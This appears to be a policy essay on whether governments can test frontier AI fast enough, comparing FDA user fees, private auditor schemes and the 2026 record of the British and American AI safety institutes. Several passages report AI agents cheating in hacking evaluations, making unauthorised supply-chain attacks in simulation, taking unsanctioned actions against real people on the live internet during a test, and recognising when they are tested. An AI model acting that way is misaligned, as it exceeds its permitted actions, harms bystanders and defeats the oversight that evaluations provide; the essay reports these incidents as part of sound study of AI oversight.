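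The FDA is still a good test of whether more money can clear a government agency's backlog. Before 1992 the agency had too few reviewers and could not afford computers for all of them, according to the FDA's white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2005). Patients in other countries got new AIDS drugs sooner than American patients did. Congress then let the FDA charge companies a fee for each application and yearly fees for their factories and products, and the FDA committed to faster reviews. Its review staff grew from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004. The table gives median approval times in months. "Priority" drugs are those that promise a significant advance on existing treatments.

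| Applications | 1993 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Standard drugs, GAO's count | 27 | 14 (2001) |
| Standard drugs and biological products, FDA's count | 22.1 | 13.8 (2003) |
| Priority drugs and biological products, FDA's count | 13.2 | 6.4 (2003) |

The fees do not account for all of the speedup. An earlier GAO study found that the average time to approval had already dropped from 33 months for applications submitted in 1987 to 19 months for those submitted in 1992. Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and colleagues (2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. One of the researchers, Mark Fendrick, advised, "If you want more rapid assessment of new drugs, hire more people." The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than its source. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) reports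 that staff numbers had been rising quickly on federal money for about five years before the fees.

That supports central testing whoever pays, but only up to a point. If every 100 added staff had cut reviews by 3.3 months, the 1,226 added by 2004 would have cut them by 40 months, which is more than the whole review took, so additional reviewers must eventually have helped less. The GAO also found that the approval time for standard drugs with a new active ingredient rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2001. It found that the faster schedule had increased reviewers' workload and might be causing them to leave and giving them less time for training.

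The FDA could also expand gradually. It doubled its review staff over twelve years, while applications grew by a little over half. An AI agency whose workload doubled every year could not keep up by hiring at that pace, but one that tested only frontier models might not need so many new staff. At the FDA's 2006 application fee of $767,400, 15 models a year would bring in about $11.5 million, slightly more than CAISSI's yearly allocation.

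Critics object that an agency comes to depend on whoever pays its staff. *FDA depends on industry funding*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes 70 closed meetings between September 2015 and January 2016 in which FDA officials negotiated goals with drug companies. By then, companies provided almost three-quarters of the funding for the agency's work on prescription drugs.

More worrying evidence comes from Daniel Carpenter, the first author of the 2003 study, who later compared drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. Companies withdrew the deadline drugs 5.5 times as often, and those drugs were 4.4 times as likely to get the most serious safety warning, according to Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008). Harvard Magazine reports that the researchers checked whether these drugs were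 riskier to begin with and found no sign of it. The GAO's figures for all drugs are less alarming, with safety withdrawals rising from 3.10% of drugs approved in the eight years before the fee law to 3.47% in the eight years after. The FDA replied that this was not a real increase, given how few withdrawals there were.

The FDA defends its fees by saying that a bank collects them and that reviewers generally don't know whether or how much a company has paid. The law also requires Congress to keep up its own funding, so the fees cannot simply replace public money. These rules deal fairly well with the fear that a company could buy a favourable verdict, but they do nothing about the deadlines the agency accepted in exchange for the fees. An AI agency could charge a compulsory levy without promising any particular speed in return.

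A single government agency would still face a deadline, because the developer chooses the launch date. AISI's staff already list doing rigorous work on tight timelines as a key challenge, even though no company pays them a fee. They considered doing most of their testing on an earlier, similar version of each model, but did not yet know how similar the two versions would have to be.

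## The case for private testers supervised by a public body

A government agency that tests models itself has to hire staff away from the companies it tests, usually for less money, and wait for budget approval. Supporters of supervised private testing think independent organisations could grow faster because they can raise their own funds and pay salaries closer to market rates. The government would keep control by choosing who may test and checking their work.

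Private testers already exist, but hardly anyone supervises them. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the riskiest models are to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In the United States, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). But developers currently tend to pick their own testers and negotiate private contracts with them, which gives the developers considerable influence over what the testers examine and publish.

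### Licensed regulators and accredited auditors

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two complaints. Governments lack the technical skill to turn a law into a working test. Industry standards bodies have the skill, but no voter ever asked them to decide how much risk is acceptable. (Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy the services he proposes.) Their solution is a market that works as follows:

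1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires every developer to buy the services of one of them.
4. The private regulator writes the tests and runs them. With the government's authority, it can also impose requirements and collect fines.
5. The government keeps measuring the outcome, and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that falls short.

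Developers can switch between private regulators, so the regulators compete on price and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on leniency, because all of them must achieve the same outcome to keep their licences. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* described both the licences and the competition in 2020.

The design works best where harm is frequent enough to measure. A government can compare the accident rates of cars under two regulators, but it can't wait for biological attacks to make the same comparison. For these attacks, Hadfield and Clark propose that a group of experts judge whether a regulator's red teaming "warrants high confidence" that a model resists the best known attacks. The government then has to assess the testing method, which requires the expertise it was already short of. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need to recruit technical experts,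 though perhaps fewer.

Competition among private regulators also requires enough customers. The two authors warn that a market with only two or three developers could hardly support several regulators. Since three companies made more than 40% of 2025's notable models, regulatory markets probably work better for the many models behind the frontier than for the most advanced ones.

Other proposals make joining voluntary. Under Fathom's proposal, a company could earn a seal of approval by passing the checks of a licensed "independent verification organisation". A state could reward companies that earn the seal with some legal protection. A voluntary scheme is easier to get through a legislature, but a careless developer can do without the seal.

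Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would have auditors examine the whole company as well as its models. A model may do well on every test while the company uses a more dangerous one internally, or ignores its own rules about when to release. Their proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how far the auditor has to take the company's word:

- **Level 1** takes a few weeks to a few months and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors test a system from outside, read documents and interview key staff, but largely trust what the company tells them.
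- **Level 2** takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, ask staff how they really make decisions, and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.
- **Level 3** runs for several years and costs several million dollars a year. Auditors can look at any model, record or decision, and someone other than the company pays them.
- **Level 4** is meant to catch deliberate deception by a company with plenty of money and skill. It adds unannounced inspections and checks on the computer hardware, at a similar or higher cost.

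Brundage and colleagues call these costs very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

Their proposal for keeping audits current is more useful than the levels. Auditors would state the conditions their conclusion depends on, such as the model version and the safeguards in use, and the conclusion would lapse automatically if any of those conditions changed. They would review things that change slowly, such as who can halt a launch, once or twice a year, and use software to continuously monitor the model's behaviour for changes. This would prevent an old certificate from misleading people about a model the company has since altered, but someone would still have to do the new audit.

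Auditors would choose their own tests within standards set by a non-profit "auditor of auditors", and the government would have the final say on those standards. The non-profit would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but neither it nor the auditors could stop a release. Pressure on developers would come from insurers, from government departments that refuse to buy unaudited systems, and possibly from a later law.

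The paper leaves open who should pay. Charities and the AI companies mostly pay now, and Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards a better arrangement by the end of 2026, perhaps a levy on the industry or payment by insurers. At their prices, audits would cost very little for an industry of this size, so money is not the main obstacle. Level 1 audits of 15 frontier models a year would cost $4.5 million to $9 million, and auditing 48 would cost $14 million to $29 million.

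Finding enough people is harder. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI in January 2026, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. It suggests that graduate students, security firms and large accounting firms could supply enough auditors for the lower levels. That seems plausible for checking records and repeating a company's tests, but less so for biological weapons, where experts are scarce for private testers and government agencies alike.

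### A standards body and a clearinghouse

In July 2026, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, proposed a permanent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. The proposal came soon after an improvised government intervention. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure.

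The AI body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier. At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Where national security is involved, it would work with federal agencies and national laboratories. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States.

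Hassabis proposes that the body update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and replace those that have become too easy. It would first consult the developers, but later write held-out tests, whose questions stay secret. Outside auditors could help, but this is still the design closest to central testing, because one organisation writes most of the tests and decides who passes. The body differs from a government agency mainly in its funding, which Hassabis wants to be large enough to attract the best specialists.

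A single body can also develop a queue, and a 30-day review requires a lot of spare capacity. In the simple queue model used earlier for the invented agency, the share of reviews that take longer than a month is

share late = e^−(capacity − arrivals)

with both rates per month. Fifteen frontier models a year is 1.25 a month. If the body could review 2.25 a month, the average review would take exactly one month, but 37% would take longer. To finish 95% of them within a month, it would need to be able to review about 4.25 a month, more than three times what arrives. Its testers would then have no model to review about 70% of the time. They could spend that time writing the next quarter's tests, so the money would not be wasted, but a body with a budget for only the average workload would miss its deadline often.

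Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) addresses a different problem, that developers choose their own testers. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. An auditor could then no longer lose a customer by writing a harsh report. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But their clearinghouse would be federal too, so a president who pressured it could influence which auditors were accredited.

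Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* avoids that danger by giving a shared fund to an independent non-profit. The fund would pay only assessors with a record in red teaming and good internal security. In either version the fee is voluntary, so the developers most in need of an audit can decline to pay it.

| Design | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
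|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Licensed private regulators, to meet outcomes set by government | The same private regulators | Developers | Private regulators, as far as the government authorises them |
| Frontier AI auditing (Brundage and colleagues) | Auditors, within standards that government approves | Accredited auditors | Undecided; now mostly charities and developers | Nobody directly |
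| FINRA-style body (Hassabis) | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories on national security | Mostly the industry | Nobody at first; later the body, for the US market |
| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | The clearinghouse sets minimum standards for auditors | Accredited auditors whom the clearinghouse assigns | Developers that opt in | Not among its four recommendations |

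Whoever writes the tests also decides what auditors will overlook, and even an honest auditor can't make up for a badly defined audit. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026), by Miranda Bogen and colleagues, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

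### Objections to a FINRA for AI

Hassabis's competitors welcomed his plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology companies, thought it better than direct government regulation. Critics replied that FINRA's own record counts against the plan. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects their evidence. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it didn't apply the label to any firm, although the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it.

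A body funded by the industry may go easy on it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare such a body with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Hassabis responds mainly by pointing to the board. He told Axios that most members would be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. FINRA's public governors must also outnumber those from the industry, but that rule has not ended the criticism. Nguyen and colleagues note that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

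Their own remedy goes further and would use no industry money to define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest organisations would run the evaluations. Companies would have to commit both money and model access for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This is a better answer than a well-chosen board, because it protects the definition of a pass even if the testers become friendly with the companies. However, somebody else would have to fund the standards.

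Another objection is that the rules would protect the companies already ahead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which a start-up or open-source developer would find much harder. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier and give open-source representatives seats on the board. The exemption would cover most small companies, but not a newcomer whose model reaches the frontier, the competitor that established companies have most reason to fear. If a level 1 audit costs around half a million dollars, the fee alone would hardly stop anyone who can afford to train such a model. Delay would be a more serious obstacle, as would tests written in consultation with the newcomer's rivals.

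Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who runs the safety organisation LawZero, objected to the voluntary start. Kahn quotes him asking for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, along with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Hassabis says only that the system could quickly become mandatory once the tests had been shown to work. He doesn't say who would decide whether they worked, and the companies would fund the body in the meantime.

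### Whether the queue only moves to the supervisor

If private testers produce hundreds of reports and a public body has to read them all, developers may wait just as long as before. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a test takes 6 tester-weeks, and that a government reviewer needs one week to check the report. With 95 systems a year, reviewing takes 95 weeks of work instead of 570. But if the number of systems doubled every year, the reviewers would have as much work after about two years and seven months as the testers had at the start.

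Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise private regulators, which would do the testing, rather than read every report itself. It might then oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. If inspecting one regulator takes 10 weeks of work a year, inspecting ten takes 100 weeks, however many models they test. The regulators would also have a reason to report competitors that cheat.

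But spot checks work badly when there are few reports. If the supervisor repeats a random 10% of the tests, a tester that files 20 careless reports has an 88% chance of having at least one checked, compared with 10% for a tester that files only one. At the frontier, where three testers might share 15 models a year, a single bad report could matter enormously and would probably go unchecked. The supervisor should therefore read every report on a frontier model, which is feasible because there are so few, and rely on samples for the rest.

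AI might also help the supervisor. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that AI agents will greatly increase what small teams can do, and that private bodies will find new ways to govern with them. A program could compare a tester's report with the raw test records far faster than a person could. But the supervisor would have to know that the program was reliable, and testers would learn which problems it missed.

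A government that spends too little on supervising private testers can also end up not supervising them at all. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before 2008, and the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after the US aviation regulator left much of the certification work to the manufacturer and lacked the money to check it. They concede that their design cannot make up for a government unwilling to regulate.

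### Encryption software: accredited laboratories and government reviewers

The United States and Canada have used private testers for encryption since 1995. When American federal agencies encrypt sensitive information, they must use products, called cryptographic modules, validated by the two governments' joint programme. The maker hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module against a published standard and sends in a report. Government reviewers read every report, question the laboratory where necessary, and issue the certificate.

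The laboratories find real faults. In NIST's early statistics, testing found security flaws in 80 of 164 modules. The delay comes afterwards, while finished reports wait for a reviewer. OpenSSL, a free encryption library that a large share of websites use, is a well-documented case. According to its developers, the report on version 3.0 went to the government in September 2021 and the certificate arrived about 11 months later, in August 2022. A later version, tested under a newer standard, waited from the end of 2023 until March 2025.

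A certificate covers one version of the software, so a maker that repairs a flaw may have to offer customers either the certified version or the repaired one until the new version is certified. AI developers change their models far more often, so an 11-month review would be useless for them.

The two governments used automation and interim certificates to shorten the queue. Accrediting more laboratories would only have sent more reports to the same reviewers. NIST automated the tests of the mathematical algorithms, so that a laboratory's software exchanges test questions and answers directly with a government server. It also began a project with industry to automate more of the evidence about whole modules. In 2024 the programme started giving modules already in the queue interim certificates, which are valid for two years instead of the usual five. An AI supervisor could copy both measures,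 but encryption algorithms are much easier to test automatically than AI because each test question has exactly one right answer.

### Medical devices: too few approved testers

Europe's system for certifying medical devices ran into a shortage earlier in the process. Manufacturers must pay a private organisation, called a notified body, to certify any device above the lowest risk class before anyone can sell it in the European Union. Governments approve and inspect the notified bodies, much as Hadfield and Clark propose for AI, but don't review each certificate.

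This light supervision failed when a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a notified body's certificate. In 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules and made every notified body apply for approval again. National authorities and experts from the European Commission and other countries took a long time to assess the applicants. The approved bodies then had to examine thousands of existing devices under the new rules.

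By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between the start of 2023 and May 2024. The notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then, so hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe.

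The EU responded mainly by extending the deadline. In March 2023 it gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, provided they applied for a new certificate by May 2024. Authorities also encouraged remote inspections and told notified bodies to reuse earlier evidence where they could. The number of approved bodies rose from 36 at the time of the proposal to about 50 in 2025, so capacity did grow, but years later than lawmakers had assumed.

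An extension was tolerable because most of the devices had been in use for years and doctors knew their faults, but a new AI model has no such record. The EU's code of practice for AI already allows for a shortage of testers. Brundage and colleagues note that it requires independent evaluation only as far as a developer can find qualified evaluators. This prevents a queue, but it lets models through without independent testing. To avoid both problems, a government has to accredit testers first and then make testing compulsory, starting with the few models that the available testers can handle.

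## How much the British and American agencies have been able to test

In February 2024, only about three months after its launch, the UK AI Safety Institute announced that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model and would pick those it thought most likely to have harmful abilities. Its staff estimated this from rough indicators such as the computing power used to train a model, and also considered how easily people would be able to get access to it. By October 2024, staff were describing a simpler rule, saying that the institute had concentrated in its first year on systems likely to match or beat the best general-purpose models of the day.

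No law makes a developer wait for AISI, so if the staff can't get to a model, the company releases it without AISI's results. An agency that chooses what to test may never have a visible queue, so counting waiting models won't settle whether Warner was right. A better check is whether the agencies have tested the models that matter, early enough for someone to act on the results.

The selection rules also have gaps. Training compute is fairly easy to estimate, but a model can do more when given more computing power during a task. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that raising the usual limit on that power changed how capable AI agents appeared to be and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. A rule that favours the best models also misses cheaper ones that catch up later, though AISI has partly addressed this by testing some downloadable models.

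### Staff, money and output

Warner worried mainly about a shortage of people, and Britain has done a good deal to address it. The AI Security Institute's chair recalled in a progress report that the responsible department employed only one AI researcher in June 2023. The institute had two dozen by February 2024 and over 30 by May. It later reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It has also had outside help from the start, including 22 partner organisations by February 2024.

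The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. The totals in the last row come from the agencies themselves.

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI, now CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | "Tiny", according to ABC News |
| Testing completed | Over 30 models by December 2025 | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026 |

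AISI counts models and CAISI counts evaluations, so their totals don't show that the Americans have tested more with fewer resources. If a team tests one model for hacking skill, knowledge of biology and weak safeguards, that could count as one model or three evaluations. Forty evaluations might therefore cover 40 models or only 13. The two totals also can't be added together, because the agencies tested some models jointly, including the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

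AISI tested 30 models in the 25 months from November 2023 to December 2025. That is about 14 a year, close to the 14 to 16 frontier models a year that Kumar and Manning forecast, but only about one in six of the 193 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2024 and 2025. AISI therefore seems to have had roughly enough capacity to test frontier models but far too little to test the rest, as its selection rules would suggest.

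But a total of 30 doesn't show how thorough the tests were or whether the results came in time. AISI said in 2024 that it would publish only a selection of its results, and the titles and summaries on its list of publications name only about a dozen models it has evaluated. Some of those publications cover a single danger, such as the reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which are about hacking.

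Testing a model properly has also become more work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that evaluators need to give recent models a lot of computing power to see what they can do. It also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so someone has to check how a model got its score before relying on it. To save time, AISI has written one program that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and another that helps staff follow what an agent did. Even with these tools, four times as many researchers can't necessarily test four times as many models.

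Money may be a tighter limit in the United States. If the centre had received $10 million a year for its first two and a half years and spent it all on testing, 40 evaluations would have cost about $625,000 each, slightly more than Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate for a basic private audit. At that price, three evaluations for each of 15 frontier models would cost about $28 million a year, nearly three times the centre's allocation. The true cost per evaluation is probably lower, since the centre has other duties, but it can't afford to test every frontier model in much depth.

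Its access to models, however, improved in May 2026. Besides the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the centre renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements allow joint research and tests before and after release. Chris Fall, then the centre's director, said they would "help us scale our work in the public interest". They gave the centre access to models from five of the leading American developers, but it lacked the staff to make full use of that access.

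Chinese developers are outside these agreements, so the agencies can test their models only after public release. In July 2026 the two agencies published a joint assessment of one such model, Kimi K3, and found it worse at hacking than the leading American models. Working together like this can help agencies with small staffs do more.

### Faster releases and the products built on them

Models arrive unevenly, which an average of 14 a year does not show. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Google then released four models in seven weeks, the last on 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Counting only these releases, the three companies launched seven models in about eight weeks, a rate of roughly 45 a year.

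In the earlier example of three-tier testing, two teams needed 64 weeks of work for 15 models, or a little over four weeks per model. At that rate, seven models would take about 30 weeks of work, but two teams can do only 16 in eight weeks. They would finish about seven weeks late, well after the companies had released the models. AISI can presumably field more than two teams, and some of the seven may be versions of the same underlying model that need less testing. Still, an agency with more than enough staff to test a year's releases could fall behind if many of them came out in one autumn.

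Products built on the models far outnumber the models themselves. In one study, AISI looked at 177,000 tools for AI agents, meaning software that lets an agent do things such as search files or send messages. One team spending a week on each would need about 3,400 years to test them all. Nobody proposes doing that, and most of the tools are probably harmless, but testing even one in a thousand would take the team more than three years. No plausible budget would let a government agency test these products itself, and testing many of them requires much less secret knowledge than testing a frontier model.

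### What interrupted testing in 2026

AISI's worst problems in 2026 concerned access to new models and had little to do with staff numbers. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI their new models until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Kelly, a senior official justified it by saying that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

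On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. Developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which matches the gap between the two newspaper reports.

The actual interruption was probably longer. Earlier in September, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The three models of 22 September were already on sale when the White House's request became public. If the companies complied, AISI lost the chance to test those models before release, whatever happened in October.

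It could still do other work during the dispute. On 28 September, it published findings on another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, that model made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

AISI was also dealing with an accident from late July 2026, when some agents in a routine hacking evaluation took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, this happened in 10 of 122 runs. The most serious attempts failed, and investigators found no real-world harm from any of the runs. Staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' anti-hacking filters to find out the most the models could do.

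They contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

AISI then paused its riskiest hacking evaluations for about two months while it tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. Several teams worked on these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI resumed most evaluation work in the week of 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

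The pause overlapped with the White House's request, so even if Anthropic and OpenAI had handed over their September models before launch, AISI could not have run its riskiest hacking tests on them in time. The dispute over access may therefore have made little difference to this kind of test, though it got more attention than the pause.

In the United States the trouble was mostly political. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lasted only days as director and was reportedly pushed out. The head of NIST has also run the centre since Fall resigned. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one company it tests finds it useful.

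The centre has stopped publishing its safety reports, though it still had a part in the Kimi K3 assessment in July. It may be testing as much as ever and sharing the results only with officials and the developers, or it may have nearly stopped testing. Outsiders can't tell which, and they can't use its results.

### Which of these problems shared standards would solve

These setbacks have four different causes: too few staff, no legal right to see the models, political control, and an accident. Published standards would help most with the shortage of staff, especially for products built on released models. A bank that wants to use an AI agent could hire a laboratory to test it using AISI's method, without AISI's involvement. Standards would help less at the frontier, where the staff shortage is less serious and the same few specialists would be in demand whoever ran the tests.

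Standards would do almost nothing about the lack of legal power, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee ranks second among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. A private laboratory with a copy of AISI's method has no more right to an unreleased model than AISI does, and may well have less influence with the developer. Once a model is on sale, outside testers can start without anyone's permission. With a published method, several laboratories could have started testing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. But they would have been testing the public version with its safeguards on, and only after any damage from a bad release had begun.

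A law would fix more of this, but perhaps not all. Britain could make early access a condition of selling a model there, but an American company might then have to choose between breaking British law and defying its own government. The White House has considerable influence even when it only makes requests. In June 2026 it issued an executive order asking companies to submit new models for review before release, and Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, at the administration's request. A White House official said decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Under that much pressure at home, a company might prefer to delay its British launch.

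Shared standards offer more protection against political control than a single testing agency does. If one agency does all the testing, a government can hide the results by telling it to stop publishing. It would have much more trouble silencing a dozen laboratories in several countries. The US government could still ask developers to keep unreleased models from all of those laboratories, so the protection mainly covers models already on the market. The protection also depends on who controls the standard. If CAISI wrote the method and the White House disliked the results, officials could weaken the next version.

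The accident is the hardest case. AISI says its choices about internet access and filters had been common practice in frontier testing, so testers in effect already shared an informal standard, and it was unsafe. A written standard could have spread the same mistake to every laboratory that followed it, but it could also spread the correction. AISI published its lessons partly so that other evaluators could use them.

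Having more laboratories also raises the chance that something goes wrong at one of them. If each had a 5% chance of a serious incident in a year, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one incident among 20 laboratories would be about 64%. But a pause at one of the 20 would stop only a small part of the world's testing, whereas AISI's pause stopped all of Britain's riskiest government tests at once. Fewer and better-guarded sites seem worth the occasional halt for tests where an escaped agent could do real damage, while the wider network is the better choice for ordinary products.

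Warner was right that one institute could not test everything, and AISI said so itself. But he expected the trouble to come from too many models and too few people, and the worst interruptions of 2026 had other causes. If Britain had followed his advice in 2024, it would still have lost early access to the September models.

### AISI's position at the end of 2026

His worry about speed may yet prove right. In May 2026 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, said she was kept up at night by how fast the technology moves compared with governments, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving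 itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times reported that they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee and control it.

That warning is about controlling AI and doesn't show that AISI has a backlog, but it does bear on AISI's capacity to test. If companies build models faster because AI does more of the work, the number of frontier models might start to double every year, as in the invented queue. AISI could also use AI to speed up its testing, though people would still have to decide what to test for and whether to trust the results.

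In response, the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October 2026 to test new systems and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, that would raise AISI's yearly budget by about 60%. Even spread over ten, it would add more each year than CAISI's entire allocation. The money should make a staff shortage less likely, but it doesn't give AISI the right to see any model.

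The mention of standards brings official policy closer to what Warner wanted. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to work with developers on voluntary best practice that could later inform formal standards. The plan's stated reasons are that rapid progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. But these standards would mostly cover how a company develops AI, whereas Warner wanted methods that other people could use to test it.

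AISI's free software, Inspect, is nearer to his idea. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes and independent testers already use it, including some in the United States. They want AISI to help set requirements for British testing firms too, so that the national accreditation body could then certify those firms. They also warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. The people who would write those requirements are largely the same people who test the models, so for the next few years AISI may have to do less of one to do more of the other.

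## How quickly a published test stops being informative

Tests of AI quickly stop being useful, so the people who write a standard have to rewrite it often, which takes more of their time.

Published tests most visibly stop being informative through saturation, when most new models score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a well-known set of hacking exercises, according to *The AI Security Landscape* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Another model that completed every task would get the same score whether it was slightly better than Mythos Preview or ten times better.

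Published tests can also leak into training data. Developers train models on text from the internet, so if someone posts the answers to a test, a later model may learn them and repeat them instead of working them out, even though nobody meant to cheat. Developers who care about their score on a well-known test may also adjust a model until it does well there, without making it much better at the skill being tested. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that they can take such shortcuts "even unintentionally" if the test has no secret, held-out tasks.

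A test can also become less informative because its elicitation is now too weak. Elicitation is the effort, tools and computing power a tester uses to get a model's best performance. Limits that were generous for 2024 models may stop a 2026 model halfway through a task it would otherwise have finished.

These faults cause different mistakes. Saturation is easy to spot because models get full marks. Leakage and optimising raise scores. On a test of hacking skill, this makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is a fairly safe mistake. On a test of safeguards, it makes a model look safer than it is, which is worse, because a developer can train a model to refuse the published requests and little else. Weak elicitation is most worrying in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score suggests the model is safe.

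Some models also recognise when someone is testing them or exploit gaps in the scoring, which can spoil even a brand-new test.

### How fast models are catching up with AISI's tasks

AISI has the best public measurements of this for hacking. It uses a set of short, self-contained tasks and assigns each one a length, the time a human expert would need. AISI timed real experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and works out the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time.

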